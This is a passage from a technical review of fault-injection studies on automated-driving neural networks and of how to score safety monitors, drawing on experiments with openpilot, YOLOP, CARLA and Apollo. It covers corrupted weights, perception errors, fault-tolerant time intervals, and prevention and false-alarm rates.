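| One weight | ±10,000 | 16 of 20 | 4 |

The car completed 80% of its trips with a corrupted weight, the same share as without faults. The match may be luck, because the two sets of runs have different route labels. The car usually crashed when a neuron was corrupted. Piazzesi and colleagues think corrupting a weight did less harm because a network has an enormous number of weights and doesn't use all of them for any one input.

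These results don't show that disturbed activations are more dangerous than disturbed weights in a real car. On real hardware a disturbed activation normally lasts for one picture, but here it recurred at every step and so lasted as long as the weight fault. The injected values were also extreme compared with the tool's default range of −1 to 1. The method of picking weights may also have favoured harmless ones. The tool's own routine didn't work with this network, so Piazzesi and colleagues wrote another, which drew from only the first 60 or so filters in a layer. Increasing the injected value tenfold made no difference, which suggests that many of the chosen weights contributed little to the output.

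### Small network errors and sudden crashes

Huang and Liu (2023), in *Deep Learning Accelerator in Loop Reliability Evaluation for Autonomous Driving*, compared measuring how far a fault shifts the network's output with testing the fault in simulated drives. Their network took in camera images and produced steering, throttle and brake commands between −1 and 1. They flipped random bits in its inputs, weights and activations, gradually raised the rate of flips, and sent the car on 100 trips that combined 25 routes with four kinds of weather.

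As the flips became more frequent, the average error in the commands grew gradually, while the driving measures (trips completed without a collision and distance travelled) worsened much more sharply. Even at low rates, when the average error hardly differed between trips, some trips failed and others didn't. Huang and Liu wanted to simulate the faults of an accelerator, a chip for running neural networks, but that simulation was too slow to finish in a week. Their results therefore describe random bit errors rather than the faults of any particular chip.

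This is partly because an average treats all errors of the same size alike. In Huang and Liu's example of a traffic light, mistaking red for green lowers accuracy as much as mistaking green for red, but only the first is likely to cause a crash. Errors also accumulate as the car moves, so a constant error in the command can eventually close the gap ahead and cause a crash. If a fault makes a car accelerate by 0.5 m/s² more than it should, the gap is 0.25 m too short after one second and 9 m too short after six.

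### Flipping a bit in each of eight million weights

Piazzesi and colleagues corrupted too few weights to show how rare the harmful ones are. In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) tested every weight in a network. They studied two functions that control steering rather than speed: one keeps a car in the middle of its lane, and the other steers it back when it drifts towards the edge. Both functions took the lane position from YOLOP, a network with about 7.9 million weights that also detects other vehicles and marks out the drivable road.

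A simulated drive for every weight would have taken more than 264,000 hours of computing, or about 30 years. Hegde and colleagues therefore began with still images. They flipped the most significant bit of each weight in turn and recorded how far the lane position moved in three images per scenario. The nine scenarios were a straight road, a bend and a vehicle moving into the lane, each by day, at night and in rain. For each scenario, they then simulated a 23-second drive with each of the 1,000 most harmful faults. To check this shortcut, they also simulated drives with 400 faults that had little or no effect on the lane position in the still images, and those drives were close to normal.

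Even the 1,000 worst faults rarely made the car leave its lane. Hegde and colleagues report two lane departures in daylight, three at night and nine in rain, and put the rate of critical failures at 0.2% to 0.9%. Those percentages fit 1,000 runs in each condition. If the counts cover all three roads, which would make 3,000 runs per condition, the rates are a third as high.

The faults still disturbed the car. When another vehicle moved into the lane at night, 66% of them raised sideways acceleration to more than 1.5 times its fault-free value. The steering controller kept correcting the car's course and usually held it in the lane. At 12 km/h it had plenty of time to do this, and Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. In their tests of emergency lane keeping at 60 km/h, two of the more harmful faults took the car out of its lane. This function is itself a safeguard, but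 in this set-up it got the lane position from the corrupted network and had no other source to check it against.

Faults in 19 of the network's layers never changed the lane position. Engineers call such faults masked, because a later part of the system absorbs the error. But some of those layers mainly serve other tasks, such as detecting objects. A fault there might make the network stop detecting the car ahead, and a lane-keeping test would not reveal it. The low failure rates therefore can't be applied to speed control, even for the same network.

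### Harmful bits in openpilot's network

Zhao and colleagues' experiments with openpilot are closer to the subject. They cite an earlier estimate that a production driver assistance system has more than 53 billion places where two bits could flip, far too many to try. So they rank the weights by how strongly the network's predicted path depends on them, then search the highest-ranked weights for the bits that, when flipped, push this path furthest in a chosen direction, such as forwards.

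Zhao and colleagues ran 400 simulated drives with each method. The car started at 35 mph, 50 m behind another vehicle, and either followed it round a bend, came up behind it as it slowed or stopped, or had a third vehicle cut in. Without faults, the car never came too close to the vehicle ahead. The table gives results for faults that they triggered when the situation was already risky.

| How they chose the two bits | Runs | Following too closely | Front collisions |
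|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole network | 400 | 0.5% | 0% |
| At random from the 20 most important weights | 400 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| By the search, all fault types | 400 | 42.25% | 24.5% |
| By the search, acceleration only | 80 | 60% | 43.75% |
| By the search, acceleration only, openpilot 0.10.3 | 40 | 35% | 27.5% |

The 42.25% is an average over five types of fault, two of which were meant only to make the car steer, so the 60% is more informative for speed control. In those runs, the hazard came on average 4.7 seconds after the fault began, which leaves some time for a driver or a monitor to act. The last row shows that the problem persists in a much newer network with a different design, although those runs covered only two of the four traffic situations.

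The comparison with random bits exaggerates the benefit of the search. A computer stores a weight as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction. The comparison methods flipped only sign bits, while the search chose mostly among exponent and sign bits. In the 32-bit format of the older network, flipping the sign of 0.5 gives −0.5, but flipping its highest exponent bit gives a number with 39 digits. Some of the gap between 0.5% and 42.25% must come from the kind of bit flipped rather than the choice of weight. Zhao and colleagues didn't test random double flips drawn from all the bits, which would be needed for a fair estimate of their effect on openpilot.

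They also claim 29.56 times as many hazards as the best comparison method, but this figure includes lane departures as well as following-distance hazards. For following distance alone, the best comparison method reached 3%, so the ratio is about 14.

Zhao and colleagues say such systems usually include automatic emergency braking, but they don't report running it in these drives. They also don't report a simulated driver or openpilot's limits on acceleration and braking. They conclude that corrupted weights can delay or suppress openpilot's warnings, but they give no count of warnings, so the size of the effect is unknown.

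### Why the length of a fault matters

A fault is dangerous only if it changes the output by enough and for long enough. Most corrupted weights don't change it by enough. The faults that Hegde and colleagues injected lasted the whole drive, but nearly all of them were harmless.

A fault that changes the output lasts for one picture if it is in an activation, but remains for later pictures if it is in a weight.

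The running example shows how much this matters. The car is 20 m behind a slower one and closing at 8.94 m/s. Suppose it should brake at 3.5 m/s², but a fault makes it accelerate at 2 m/s² for t seconds before it brakes. (These are the command limits from Chen and colleagues' simulation.) If the car ahead holds its speed and every command takes effect at once, the smallest gap in metres is

gap = 20 − (8.94t + t²) − (8.94 + 2t)² / 7

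The first bracket is the distance lost during the fault, and the last term is the distance lost while braking afterwards. The table assumes a network that processes 20 pictures per second, as Hegde and colleagues' network did.

| Pictures affected | Length of fault (s) | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.6 | collision |

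An error in one picture reduces the car's safety margin by 0.7 m, which causes a crash only if the car had less than 0.7 m to spare. Such moments are rare, which may help explain why none of the 5,000 random faults that Jha and colleagues injected in their DriveFI work led to a hazard. A corrupted weight with the same effect on the command uses up the whole margin in 0.6 seconds.

This is a calculation, not a measurement. A real car takes time to respond, and some networks also use earlier frames. The version of openpilot that Gao and colleagues describe uses frames from about the last 1.4 seconds, so a single damaged frame could affect its output for longer than one frame. Piazzesi and colleagues renewed their faults at every step, and Hegde and Zhao and their colleagues left theirs in place, so none of them measured how quickly a car recovers from a brief error.

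### Wrong objects at a junction

Nascimento and colleagues came closest to testing duration. They left the network out and corrupted the list of vehicles that the controller receives. They call these errors hallucinations. The simulated car started 250 m from the junction, where five vehicles with right of way were due to cross its path. A simple controller predicted the gaps between them, chose one and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in the middle of it. The list was based on the vehicles' true positions in the simulator, with some sensor noise added in every run. No monitor checked the list or the controller's decisions.

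The researchers ran 18,356 simulations, 8,695 of them without injected errors, and report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high as in the runs without injected errors. The fitted model implies a collision in about 1.3% of the runs without injected errors and in about 4% of the runs with the injection software on.

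| Injected error | Odds ratio for a collision | Average loss of distance to the nearest vehicle (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Real vehicle missing | 5.20 | 1.42 |
| Part of the view blind | 4.92 | 1.85 |
| Positions rotated | 2.52 | 1.72 |
| Vehicle that doesn't exist | 2.23 | 1.60 |
| Information late | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| Distances scaled up or down | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.52 |

Five of the six errors raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, scaled distances, apparently only narrowed the margin. The car passed the nearest vehicle 1.52 m closer than the normal 8.62 m, but didn't crash significantly more often. Nascimento and colleagues see this as a risk that a count of collisions would miss.

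The distance figures are doubtful, however. In half of the runs with injection, the error was either present for the whole run or absent. The chance of it being present was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so on average only about 18% of these runs contained any error. The rest should have looked like the normal runs. Yet the average distance over all these runs was 1.73 m shorter than normal. For the errors to explain this, each run with an error would have had to lose about 9.5 m, which is more than the 8.62 m available. The loss also hardly varied with the chance of an error. It was 1.62 m at 1% and 1.52 m at 25%. Some other difference between the two sets of runs, perhaps the injection software itself, probably accounts for most of the loss.

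The collision figures are more believable because they rise with the chance of an error. The odds of a collision didn't differ significantly from normal when that chance was 1% or 5%, but they were 2.36 times as high at 10%, 3.47 times as high at 25% and 8.53 times as high at 50%.

In the other half of the runs, the software chose whether to inject an error anew at each control cycle, about every 15 milliseconds, so errors came and went. These intermittent errors raised the odds of a collision to 2.34 times normal, and lasting errors raised them to 3.86 times. Both groups spent about the same share of their total driving time with an error active, so concentrating the errors in a few runs did more harm than spreading them over many.

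The odds ratio for lasting errors also understates how dangerous they were when they occurred, because most runs in that group had no lasting error. If the error-free runs crashed at the normal rate, about 20% of the runs with a lasting error ended in a collision. This is the figure to compare with other hazard rates given a fault. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many faults became active.

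### From the junction to following a car

The effect of duration probably carries over to car following, because in both cases a controller can correct itself once good information returns. The ranking of the errors probably doesn't carry over, because it depended on the layout of the junction. Nascimento and colleagues limit their figures to this junction and this controller. Rotating all positions by 25° to the right raised the odds of a collision to 7.23 times normal, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Errors that removed or invented the first crossing vehicle raised the odds sixfold, but the same errors applied to the third lowered them to a quarter of normal.

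In car following, usually only one vehicle matters for the speed. If it disappears from the list, the controller aims for the set speed, and a gap in the traffic can't prevent a collision as it might at a junction. Missing vehicles would therefore probably remain among the most dangerous errors. On a straight road, rotation would be about equally harmful in both directions. For a car 20 m ahead, a 25° rotation shifts its apparent position 8.5 m to the side, well out of the lane. Even a 5° rotation, which made no significant difference at the junction, shifts it 1.7 m, about half a lane width.

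The junction experiment can't show how dangerous it is to brake for a nonexistent vehicle when there is traffic behind, because all the other vehicles were on the crossing road.

The biggest difference concerns scaled distances. The software scaled distances in only about 500 runs, multiplying every distance in a run by the same random factor between 0 and 2. Roughly half of those runs had a lasting error or none at all. The data are compatible with anything from a modest fall in the odds of a collision to a near tripling. Behind another car, a factor of 2 turns a gap of 20 m into 40 m and could easily keep the controller from braking. The false 58 m reading in the running example is the same kind of error, so the junction result is weakest for the error that matters most for speed control.

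## What counts as a correct response from a safety monitor

Simulated cars with corrupted weights or missing vehicles crashed partly because they had nothing on board to stop the malfunction. A safety monitor is supposed to do that, by warning the driver, limiting the controller's commands or overriding them. To judge whether a monitor responded correctly, a tester has to check four things:

1. The monitor notices the malfunction.
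2. It acts before the fault has led to the hazard.
3. Its action removes the hazard and doesn't create another.
4. It stays quiet when nothing is wrong.

A monitor can pass some of these tests and fail others. In the running example, the network reports a gap of 58 m when the car ahead is 20 m away. A monitor that calculates time to collision from the network's distance does not detect the error. A monitor with its own radar would detect it, but perhaps too late. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s², the cars still collide, because avoiding the crash takes at least 2 m/s² even if braking starts immediately. If it also brakes for bridges and road signs, drivers will soon switch it off.

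### How much time a monitor has

ISO 26262 calls the time limit the fault-tolerant time interval. It is the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event if nothing intervenes. The timing condition is

detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Detection time runs from the start of the fault until the monitor recognises it, and reaction time from then until the brakes take hold.

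Suppose a fault makes the car in the running example accelerate at 2 m/s², and the hazardous event is the crash itself. Without braking, the cars collide after 1.85 seconds, so a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react is too late. A monitor whose brakes take hold after 1.5 seconds meets the condition, but the cars still collide, because even emergency braking at 7 m/s² has to begin within 1.1 seconds to prevent the crash. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and the tester still has to check whether the monitor's action removed the hazard.

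In an injection test, the start of the interval is easy to record because the tester chose it, but the end, when the hazard begins, is harder to determine. If the hazard is a headway time under 2 seconds, the car in the example was already in a hazard when the fault began, and the interval is zero. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, write that engineers currently judge this moment subjectively, and propose a danger score from 0 to 100, calculated from distance, relative speed, acceleration and conditions such as visibility. The engineers still have to choose a threshold for each combination of malfunction, hazard, driving situation and type of harm, but they agree on it and write it down before the test. They then measure the time from injection to threshold in many tests and take the shortest.

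A monitor needs to be designed around the shortest time a fault can take to produce a hazard. Zhao and colleagues' acceleration faults in openpilot took 4.7 seconds on average to produce one, but a monitor designed around that average would respond too late in every run where the hazard developed faster. ISO 26262 also requires engineers to divide this interval among stages such as detection and reaction, but according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), it gives very little guidance on how.

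### Scoring a monitor

Researchers usually score a monitor in simulation by running the same scenarios with and without it, as the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes. The comparison shows which crashes the monitor prevented and which of its interventions were unnecessary.

Suppose a tester injects a fault into 1,000 runs, and 300 of them end in a crash without a monitor. With the monitor on, 250 of those 300 no longer crash. The monitor also brakes in 200 of the 700 harmless runs, and 10 of those 200 now end in a crash, perhaps because the car behind runs into the braking car. That leaves 50 old crashes and 10 new ones, 60 in all.

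This gives three scores. The prevention rate is the share of the original crashes that no longer happen. The rate of missed hazards is the share of those crashes that still happen, whether the monitor detected nothing, acted too late or braked too gently. The rate of needless interventions is the share of harmless runs in which the monitor acted.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three more, which they meant to work for any monitor of a learned perception system. The tester gives every run a safety score and a mission score, which measures how well the system did its job, and averages each over all runs:

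- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

In the example, a crash scores −1 for safety and any other run scores 0, so average safety is −0.30 without the monitor and −0.06 with it. Assume a car with perfect perception never crashes, so its average is 0. Each needless intervention subtracts one point from the mission score.

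| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention rate | 250 / 300 | 83.3% |
| Missed hazards | 50 / 300 | 16.7% |
| Needless interventions | 200 / 700 | 28.6% |
| Safety gain | −0.06 − (−0.30) | 0.24 |
| Residual hazard | 0 − (−0.06) | 0.06 |
| Availability cost | 200 / 1,000 | 0.20 |

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the total hazard without the monitor, here 0.30. The prevention rate of 83.3% excludes the 10 new crashes. With them included, the monitor reduced crashes from 300 to 60, or by 80%.

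The results depend on how the tester defines the scores. If the mission score instead counted completed trips, and every car that braked safely went on to its destination, 700 runs would succeed without the monitor and 940 with it. The availability cost would then be −0.24, which is a benefit. The assumption about perfect perception can also fail. In the sudden-stop situation, openpilot crashed with no fault present, and a tester who blamed a monitor for such crashes would overstate its residual hazard.

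All 1,000 runs contained a fault, so these figures don't show whether the monitor raises false alarms. Testing that requires a separate set of fault-free runs. Because nearly all real driving is fault-free, the false alarm rate largely determines whether people will tolerate the monitor.

### Spotting errors is not the same as preventing crashes

Many researchers score a monitor as an error detector. They label each camera image by whether the network got it wrong, then count how many of those errors the monitor flagged. This takes much less computation than simulating drives, but it can give very different results.

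Guerin and colleagues scored one monitor both ways. In CARLA, a car drove down a city street and a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. An emergency brake was meant to stop the car when a neural network detected a pedestrian in its path. The monitor checked for images with too little contrast and for objects that appeared suddenly from one frame to the next, and stopped the car if it found either. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with images corrupted by effects such as smoke, sun flare and missing blocks of pixels.

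| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting wrong detections | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Preventing accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Scored image by image, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and seldom raised a false alarm. In the drives, it prevented four of eight accidents but cut driving time by 80%. The loss was this large because a false alarm stopped the car, and Guerin and colleagues counted every later frame as lost, whereas a false alarm in the image count affects only one frame. Their simulated brakes also brought the car to a stop within one frame, so with real braking distances the monitor would probably have prevented fewer accidents.

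The gap was just as wide when they tested a monitor for emergency drone landings. Its safety gain was 0.805 for detecting unsafe landing sites, but 0.108 for the safety of the site where the drone landed. False alarms sometimes made the landing more dangerous because the monitor rejected the only good site. In a car, the equivalent is unwanted braking when another vehicle is following closely.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) compared monitors on all errors, meaning any missed object, and on dangerous errors, meaning a missed car in the zone directly ahead. Their monitor uses fuzzy rules, which sort driving conditions into overlapping groups, such as an overcast city street by day, and predict for each group whether an object detector will miss something. An engineer can read the rules, which isn't possible with a neural network. They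 tested the monitor on photographs from a public driving dataset against three standard classifiers and a monitor that guessed at random. In this table, the share caught is the safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard.

| Monitor | All misses caught | Availability cost | Dangerous misses caught | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 0.24 | 40% | 0.43 |
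| Naive Bayes | 39% | 0.21 | 38% | 0.39 |
| Decision tree | 47% | 0.21 | 23% | 0.40 |
| Neural network | 7% | 0.05 | 85% | 0.77 |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.03 |

The fuzzy monitor flagged about 3% of the images, and more than half of those contained a miss, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. Salvi and colleagues conclude that it can improve safety without making the perception system less available. On these figures, it preserved availability because it rarely intervened, and the car would have been equally safe without a monitor. They argue that little safety was left to gain because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. That is a fair point, but the other monitors did catch some of the remaining dangerous misses, though they reduced availability far more.

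The decision tree shows the difference between the two questions most clearly, since it caught nearly half of all misses but under a quarter of the dangerous ones. The neural network flagged about 8% of the images in one comparison and 77% in the other, so its two results are very unlikely to come from the same trained monitor. That makes them weak evidence for the reverse pattern they seem to show.

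The figures for dangerous misses are all unreliable because they rest on about a dozen images. Safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same total for every monitor, since all of them monitored the same detector. The totals differ, which suggests that Salvi and colleagues did not score all the monitors on the same images. In their scenario, a dangerous miss in one image is not enough to cause a crash. The car ahead has to go undetected in 9 consecutive images before the software loses track of it, and in 5 more before a crash becomes unavoidable. At 10 images a second, a monitor has 1.4 seconds to respond.

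Combined monitors catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera-based aircraft landing, about 20% of images led to errors. Three kinds of monitor together rejected about half of those images but reduced availability by about 0.3. They rejected roughly three good images for every bad one.

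### What perception monitors can and cannot notice

A tester can inject errors of known size to find out which ones a monitor detects before asking what it prevents. Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving*, tested a two-part monitor this way. One part compares each object's reported position with lidar measurements, which are an independent input. The other checks whether an object's reported movements are physically possible, using the same object list as the planner. The researchers took the true list of objects from CARLA, added errors, and counted how many the monitor detected.

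The lidar check found over 90% of lasting position errors once they exceeded 0.4 to 0.7 m, depending on the resolution of its map, so it would easily have caught the 38 m error in the running example. The movement check is better at finding errors that come and go. It can't find a lasting position error, because an object that always appears 38 m too far away still moves plausibly.

Speed errors were harder to detect because the lidar check covers only positions. The movement check found brief speed errors above 2 m/s but lasting ones only above 6 m/s, although Buerkle and colleagues consider an error of about 3 m/s large enough to be dangerous. If the network overestimated the speed of the car ahead by 5 m/s, the apparent closing speed would fall from 8.9 to 3.9 m/s and the apparent time to collision would rise from 2.2 to 5.1 seconds. The monitor would probably give no warning while the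 error lasted. According to the researchers' analysis, the smallest lasting error the check can find grows with the object's speed, so the check would work less well on a motorway than on the town streets they simulated.

The monitor raised few false alarms, and its two checks together took about 30 milliseconds on a modest processor. However, it could not brake the car, because Buerkle and colleagues left the response to later work. Their results therefore cover detection and false alarms, but not whether the car would have avoided a crash.

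Detecting a fault may also not be enough to choose a response. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, distinguish detecting a fault from identifying which component has it. If the camera and the lidar disagree about a car ahead, a monitor that only detects the conflict can warn the driver or brake, but one that identifies the camera as faulty could let the car keep driving on the lidar. Their method combines many small consistency checks to work out which faulty components would explain the failed checks. In simulated drives with Baidu's Apollo, it gave warning early enough to stop the car before an accident in several realistic scenarios.

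To avoid needless interventions, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, check for disagreement between sensors only inside a zone ahead of the car. The zone's size depends on speed and steering angle. A parked car well off the road that only one sensor detects therefore raises no alarm. They tested the method on a model car in a laboratory and describe how it behaved, but give no rates.

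### Updating a monitor from the crashes it missed

A learned monitor can improve if its developers train it on the failures it missed. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) automates this. Its monitor reads the messages that pass between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software, and uses the last quarter of a second of them to estimate whether the car will crash within 3 seconds. The study injected no faults, so the crashes came from Apollo's own errors in two difficult situations: vehicles cutting in on a motorway, and a junction without protected turns.

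After some initial training, their program randomly picks a simulated drive it has already run. The larger or more uneven the monitor's errors on that drive and similar ones, the more likely the program is to run a new drive with similar traffic. Otherwise, it draws the new drive's traffic from the full range of possibilities. After every 20 new drives, it retrains the monitor and recalculates the errors, continuing for six hours. The table shows the share of dangerous frames the monitor caught with its threshold set to allow false alarms in about 5% of safe frames.

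| | Motorway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous frames, before | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| All dangerous frames, after | 56.4% | 75.0% |
| Frames missed at first, after | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Frames missed at first, after six hours of random drives instead | 13.5% | 38.8% |

Targeted retraining let the monitor catch a third to a half of what it had missed. On the motorway, this worked far better than collecting more drives at random, but the monitor still failed to catch most of the frames it had missed before.

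Here too, per-frame rates don't show how often a driver would be warned. Before the extra retraining, with the false alarm rate set at 5% per frame, the monitor gave at least one warning in all 25 motorway test drives that ended in a crash. Its scores imply that it also did so in 42 of the 50 drives that ended safely, because each drive contains hundreds of frames. With the stricter setting of 1%, it warned in 21 of the 25 crash drives and about 30 of the 50 safe ones.

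Cheng and colleagues report a median of 4.2 seconds between warning and crash on the motorway and 2.8 seconds at the junction, where a simple time-to-collision alarm gave only 1.1. They label a frame as dangerous only in the last 3 seconds before a crash, so at least half of the motorway warnings began in frames labelled safe. Some of these may have been false alarms that happened to come before a crash. The monitor wasn't connected to the brakes, so the experiment can't show how many crashes the warnings would have prevented.

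### Retraining the driving network can weaken the monitor

Developers change the monitor and also retrain the driving network. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed in an experiment that a better driving network with the same monitor doesn't always make a safer car.

Researchers trained a single network to drive in the CARLA simulator by trial and error and saved five versions of it during training. The same safety monitor ran with all five versions. It was ordinary software with no learned components that used lidar to track obstacles and triggered emergency braking. Each version attempted 2,400 trips, covering 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. A trip ended when the car arrived or crashed.

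The researchers recorded every trip and replayed it with the monitor. They let the monitor brake only in the last 2 seconds before the recorded crash, and counted any earlier alert as a false alarm. If they had let it brake at any time, a needless early stop could have changed the trip so that the dangerous moment never came, and the monitor would have been credited with a crash it avoided by luck. However, the monitor could never cause a crash under this method, so the test could not reveal new crashes like the 10 in the invented example.

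The table compares crashes per 100 km for the second and fifth saved versions. The crash rate with the monitor is the crash rate without it multiplied by one minus the prevention rate.

| Traffic | Earlier driver alone | Prevention rate | With monitor | Later driver alone | Prevention rate | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 76% | 12.0 | 29 | 57% | 12.5 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 48 | 73% | 13.0 | 32 | 54% | 14.7 |
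| Twice the vehicles | 69 | 75% | 17.3 | 51 | 60% | 20.4 |
| Twice as many of both | 74 | 74% | 19.2 | 55 | 60% | 22.0 |

In every kind of traffic, the later driver crashed less than the earlier driver without the monitor but more with it. When there were twice as many vehicles, it had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it.

In normal traffic, further training removed 21 crashes per 100 km, but nearly all of these were crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. Crashes that the monitor could not prevent rose from 12.0 to 12.5. In heavier traffic, the driver with more training also got into more situations that the monitor couldn't handle. The car with driver and monitor combined became less safe, so training must have added some crashes as well as removing others.

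The replays gave 17.4 crashes per 100 km, averaged over the four kinds of traffic. Applying the prevention rate measured with the earlier driver to the later one would have predicted 10.7. This shortcut is tempting because testing the driver and the monitor separately takes far fewer runs than testing them together.

These cars crashed every few kilometres at best, and the experiment covers only one training history and one monitor. Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that such reversals are common in real cars, only that nobody should assume they are rare. The lidar monitor had an independent input, so its prevention rate dropped because the mix of dangerous situations changed, not because of corrupted data. Such a change could happen with any monitor.

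A monitor's score applies only to the versions of the monitor and driving network that were tested. For example, a prevention rate measured for emergency braking with one release of openpilot may not hold for the next. Guerin and colleagues likewise consider their three scores valid only for a specific model and a specific range of driving conditions. In a fault injection test, the score also depends on the fault model, as Buerkle and colleagues' results for brief and lasting speed errors show.

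After retraining, the tester has to repeat the runs with the new network, with and without the monitor. Replaying the old recordings isn't enough, because they contain the old network's crashes. The tester also has to measure the fault-tolerant time interval again. A retrained network may respond to the same corrupted image or weight with a stronger or longer acceleration, so a monitor that used to act in time may now act too late.

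## Simulated drives with monitors and a simulated driver switched on

The most informative simulations run openpilot, its monitors and a simulated driver together, because a monitor's score depends on the network it monitors. Chen and colleagues ran such simulations with openpilot 0.9.7 in MetaDrive. They switched on the safeguards individually and in combination, and counted the remaining accidents.

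Each run lasted up to 100 seconds on a dry motorway in bright morning light. The car cruised at 50 mph and started 60 or 230 m behind the car ahead, so that it caught up on straight roads and in bends. The car ahead then held its speed, sped up, slowed down or stopped suddenly, or another car cut in or moved out of the lane. Two starting gaps, six situations and ten repeats make 120 runs for each type of fault.

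The simulated drives used three types of fault. A distance fault added 10 m to the perceived gap when the true gap fell below 80 m, 15 m when it fell below 25 m, and 38 m when it fell below 20 m. A curvature fault changed the bend of the planned path by 3%, which steered the car towards the edge of its lane. A mixed fault combined the two.

Chen and colleagues tested three protections against these faults: emergency braking, a check on openpilot's commands and a simulated driver. The emergency brake was off, on with the same corrupted distance that openpilot used, or on with an independent input. The command check used openpilot's limits on acceleration and braking. The driver braked hard 2.5 seconds after any of five cues: a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, a speed more than 10% over the limit, a gap shorter than a car, or a vehicle cutting in. The driver also steered back to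 the middle of the lane 2.5 seconds after a lane departure warning or after coming within half a metre of a line. When commands conflicted, the emergency brake had the highest priority, followed by the driver and then the command check.

The simulated driver is never distracted, but it notices only a few cues. It responds to a steadily shrinking gap only once the gap is shorter than a car. If a car length is 5 m and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the driver will avoid a crash only if the cars are closing at less than 2 m/s.

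An independent input is realistic for many openpilot users. comma.ai's page *What is openpilot?* states that openpilot preserves the car's factory emergency braking, which does not use comma.ai's camera. In some cars, though, this braking is off while openpilot is active.

### One braking decision with two inputs

The emergency brake compares the time to collision with three thresholds, which depend on the car's own speed v in metres per second.

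| Braking force | Threshold | At 50 mph (22.4 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | v / 3.8 | 5.9 s |
| 95% | v / 5.8 | 3.9 s |
| 100% | v / 9.8 | 2.3 s |

Each divisor is a braking rate in m/s², so each threshold is the time the car would need to stop at that rate.

In the running example, the car is travelling at 50 mph, 20 m behind a car doing 30 mph. The true time to collision is 2.2 seconds, just under the last threshold, so a brake with an independent input is at full force. A brake with a shared input stays off, because the corrupted gap of 58 m gives a time to collision of 6.5 seconds, which is above the first threshold. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react can't respond within the 2.2 seconds available.

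The collision warning might still sound. Its threshold is 2.5 seconds plus the driver's stopping time, but Chen and colleagues don't give the braking rate they assumed. At 50 mph, any rate below about 5.6 m/s² would put the threshold above 6.5 seconds, and the warning would sound even with the corrupted distance, though it would not help a driver who first heard it at 20 m.

If neither car changes speed, the shared-input brake comes on 0.6 seconds later. The true gap is then 14.6 m, the corrupted gap is 52.6 m, and the corrupted time to collision has reached 5.9 seconds. Although the brake comes on late, braking at 2.7 m/s² would still be enough to avoid the crash at this closing speed.

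With this fault, a slower approach is more dangerous because the brake may never act. Below 20 m, the corrupted gap is the true gap plus 38 m, so it never falls below 38 m, even at impact. At 50 mph, the brake can therefore act only if the closing speed is above 6.5 m/s. If openpilot has slowed to 40 mph behind the car doing 30, the first threshold is 4.7 seconds, but the corrupted time to collision is still 8.5 seconds at impact, so the brake never comes on.

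### Why every run with a distance fault ended in an accident

With all safeguards off, the distance fault led to an accident in all 120 runs. The size of the errors largely explains this. In fault-free runs, openpilot settled 24 to 30 m behind the car ahead. With the errors added, the perceived gap never drops below 35 m, whatever the true gap is, so the controller keeps moving closer.

Ninety-nine of the 120 accidents were forward collisions. In the other 21, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it, even though the fault affected only the distance. Chen and colleagues attribute these 21 accidents to driving too fast in bends and to lane changes that avoided a forward collision when another car cut in.

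At a distance of about 2 m, openpilot loses the car ahead and accelerates. This malfunction was not injected, but the injected distance error brought the car close enough to trigger it. Without a fault the car would seldom get so close, so ordinary testing would rarely reveal the problem. A brake that relies on the same input then has no vehicle to brake for, which is worse than having one at the wrong distance. Because the images came from a simulator, it is unknown whether the network would also lose a real car at 2 m.

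Some of the accidents would have happened without the fault. The 120 fault-free runs had 12 accidents, ten of them in the sudden-stop situation, so the fault caused about 108 extra accidents. The monitors also get credit for preventing the other 12, although preventing those is not evidence of resistance to faults.

Those ten crashes in 20 runs also suggest that the repeats were nearly identical, because ten is the number to expect if one starting gap always led to a crash and the other never did. If so, the 120 runs give little more information than one run of each of the 12 combinations of situation and starting gap, and differences of a few percentage points are meaningless.

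### Accidents prevented after distance faults

The table shows how often each safeguard acted and the share of accidents that no longer happened.

| Switched on | Emergency brake acted | Driver braked | Accidents prevented |
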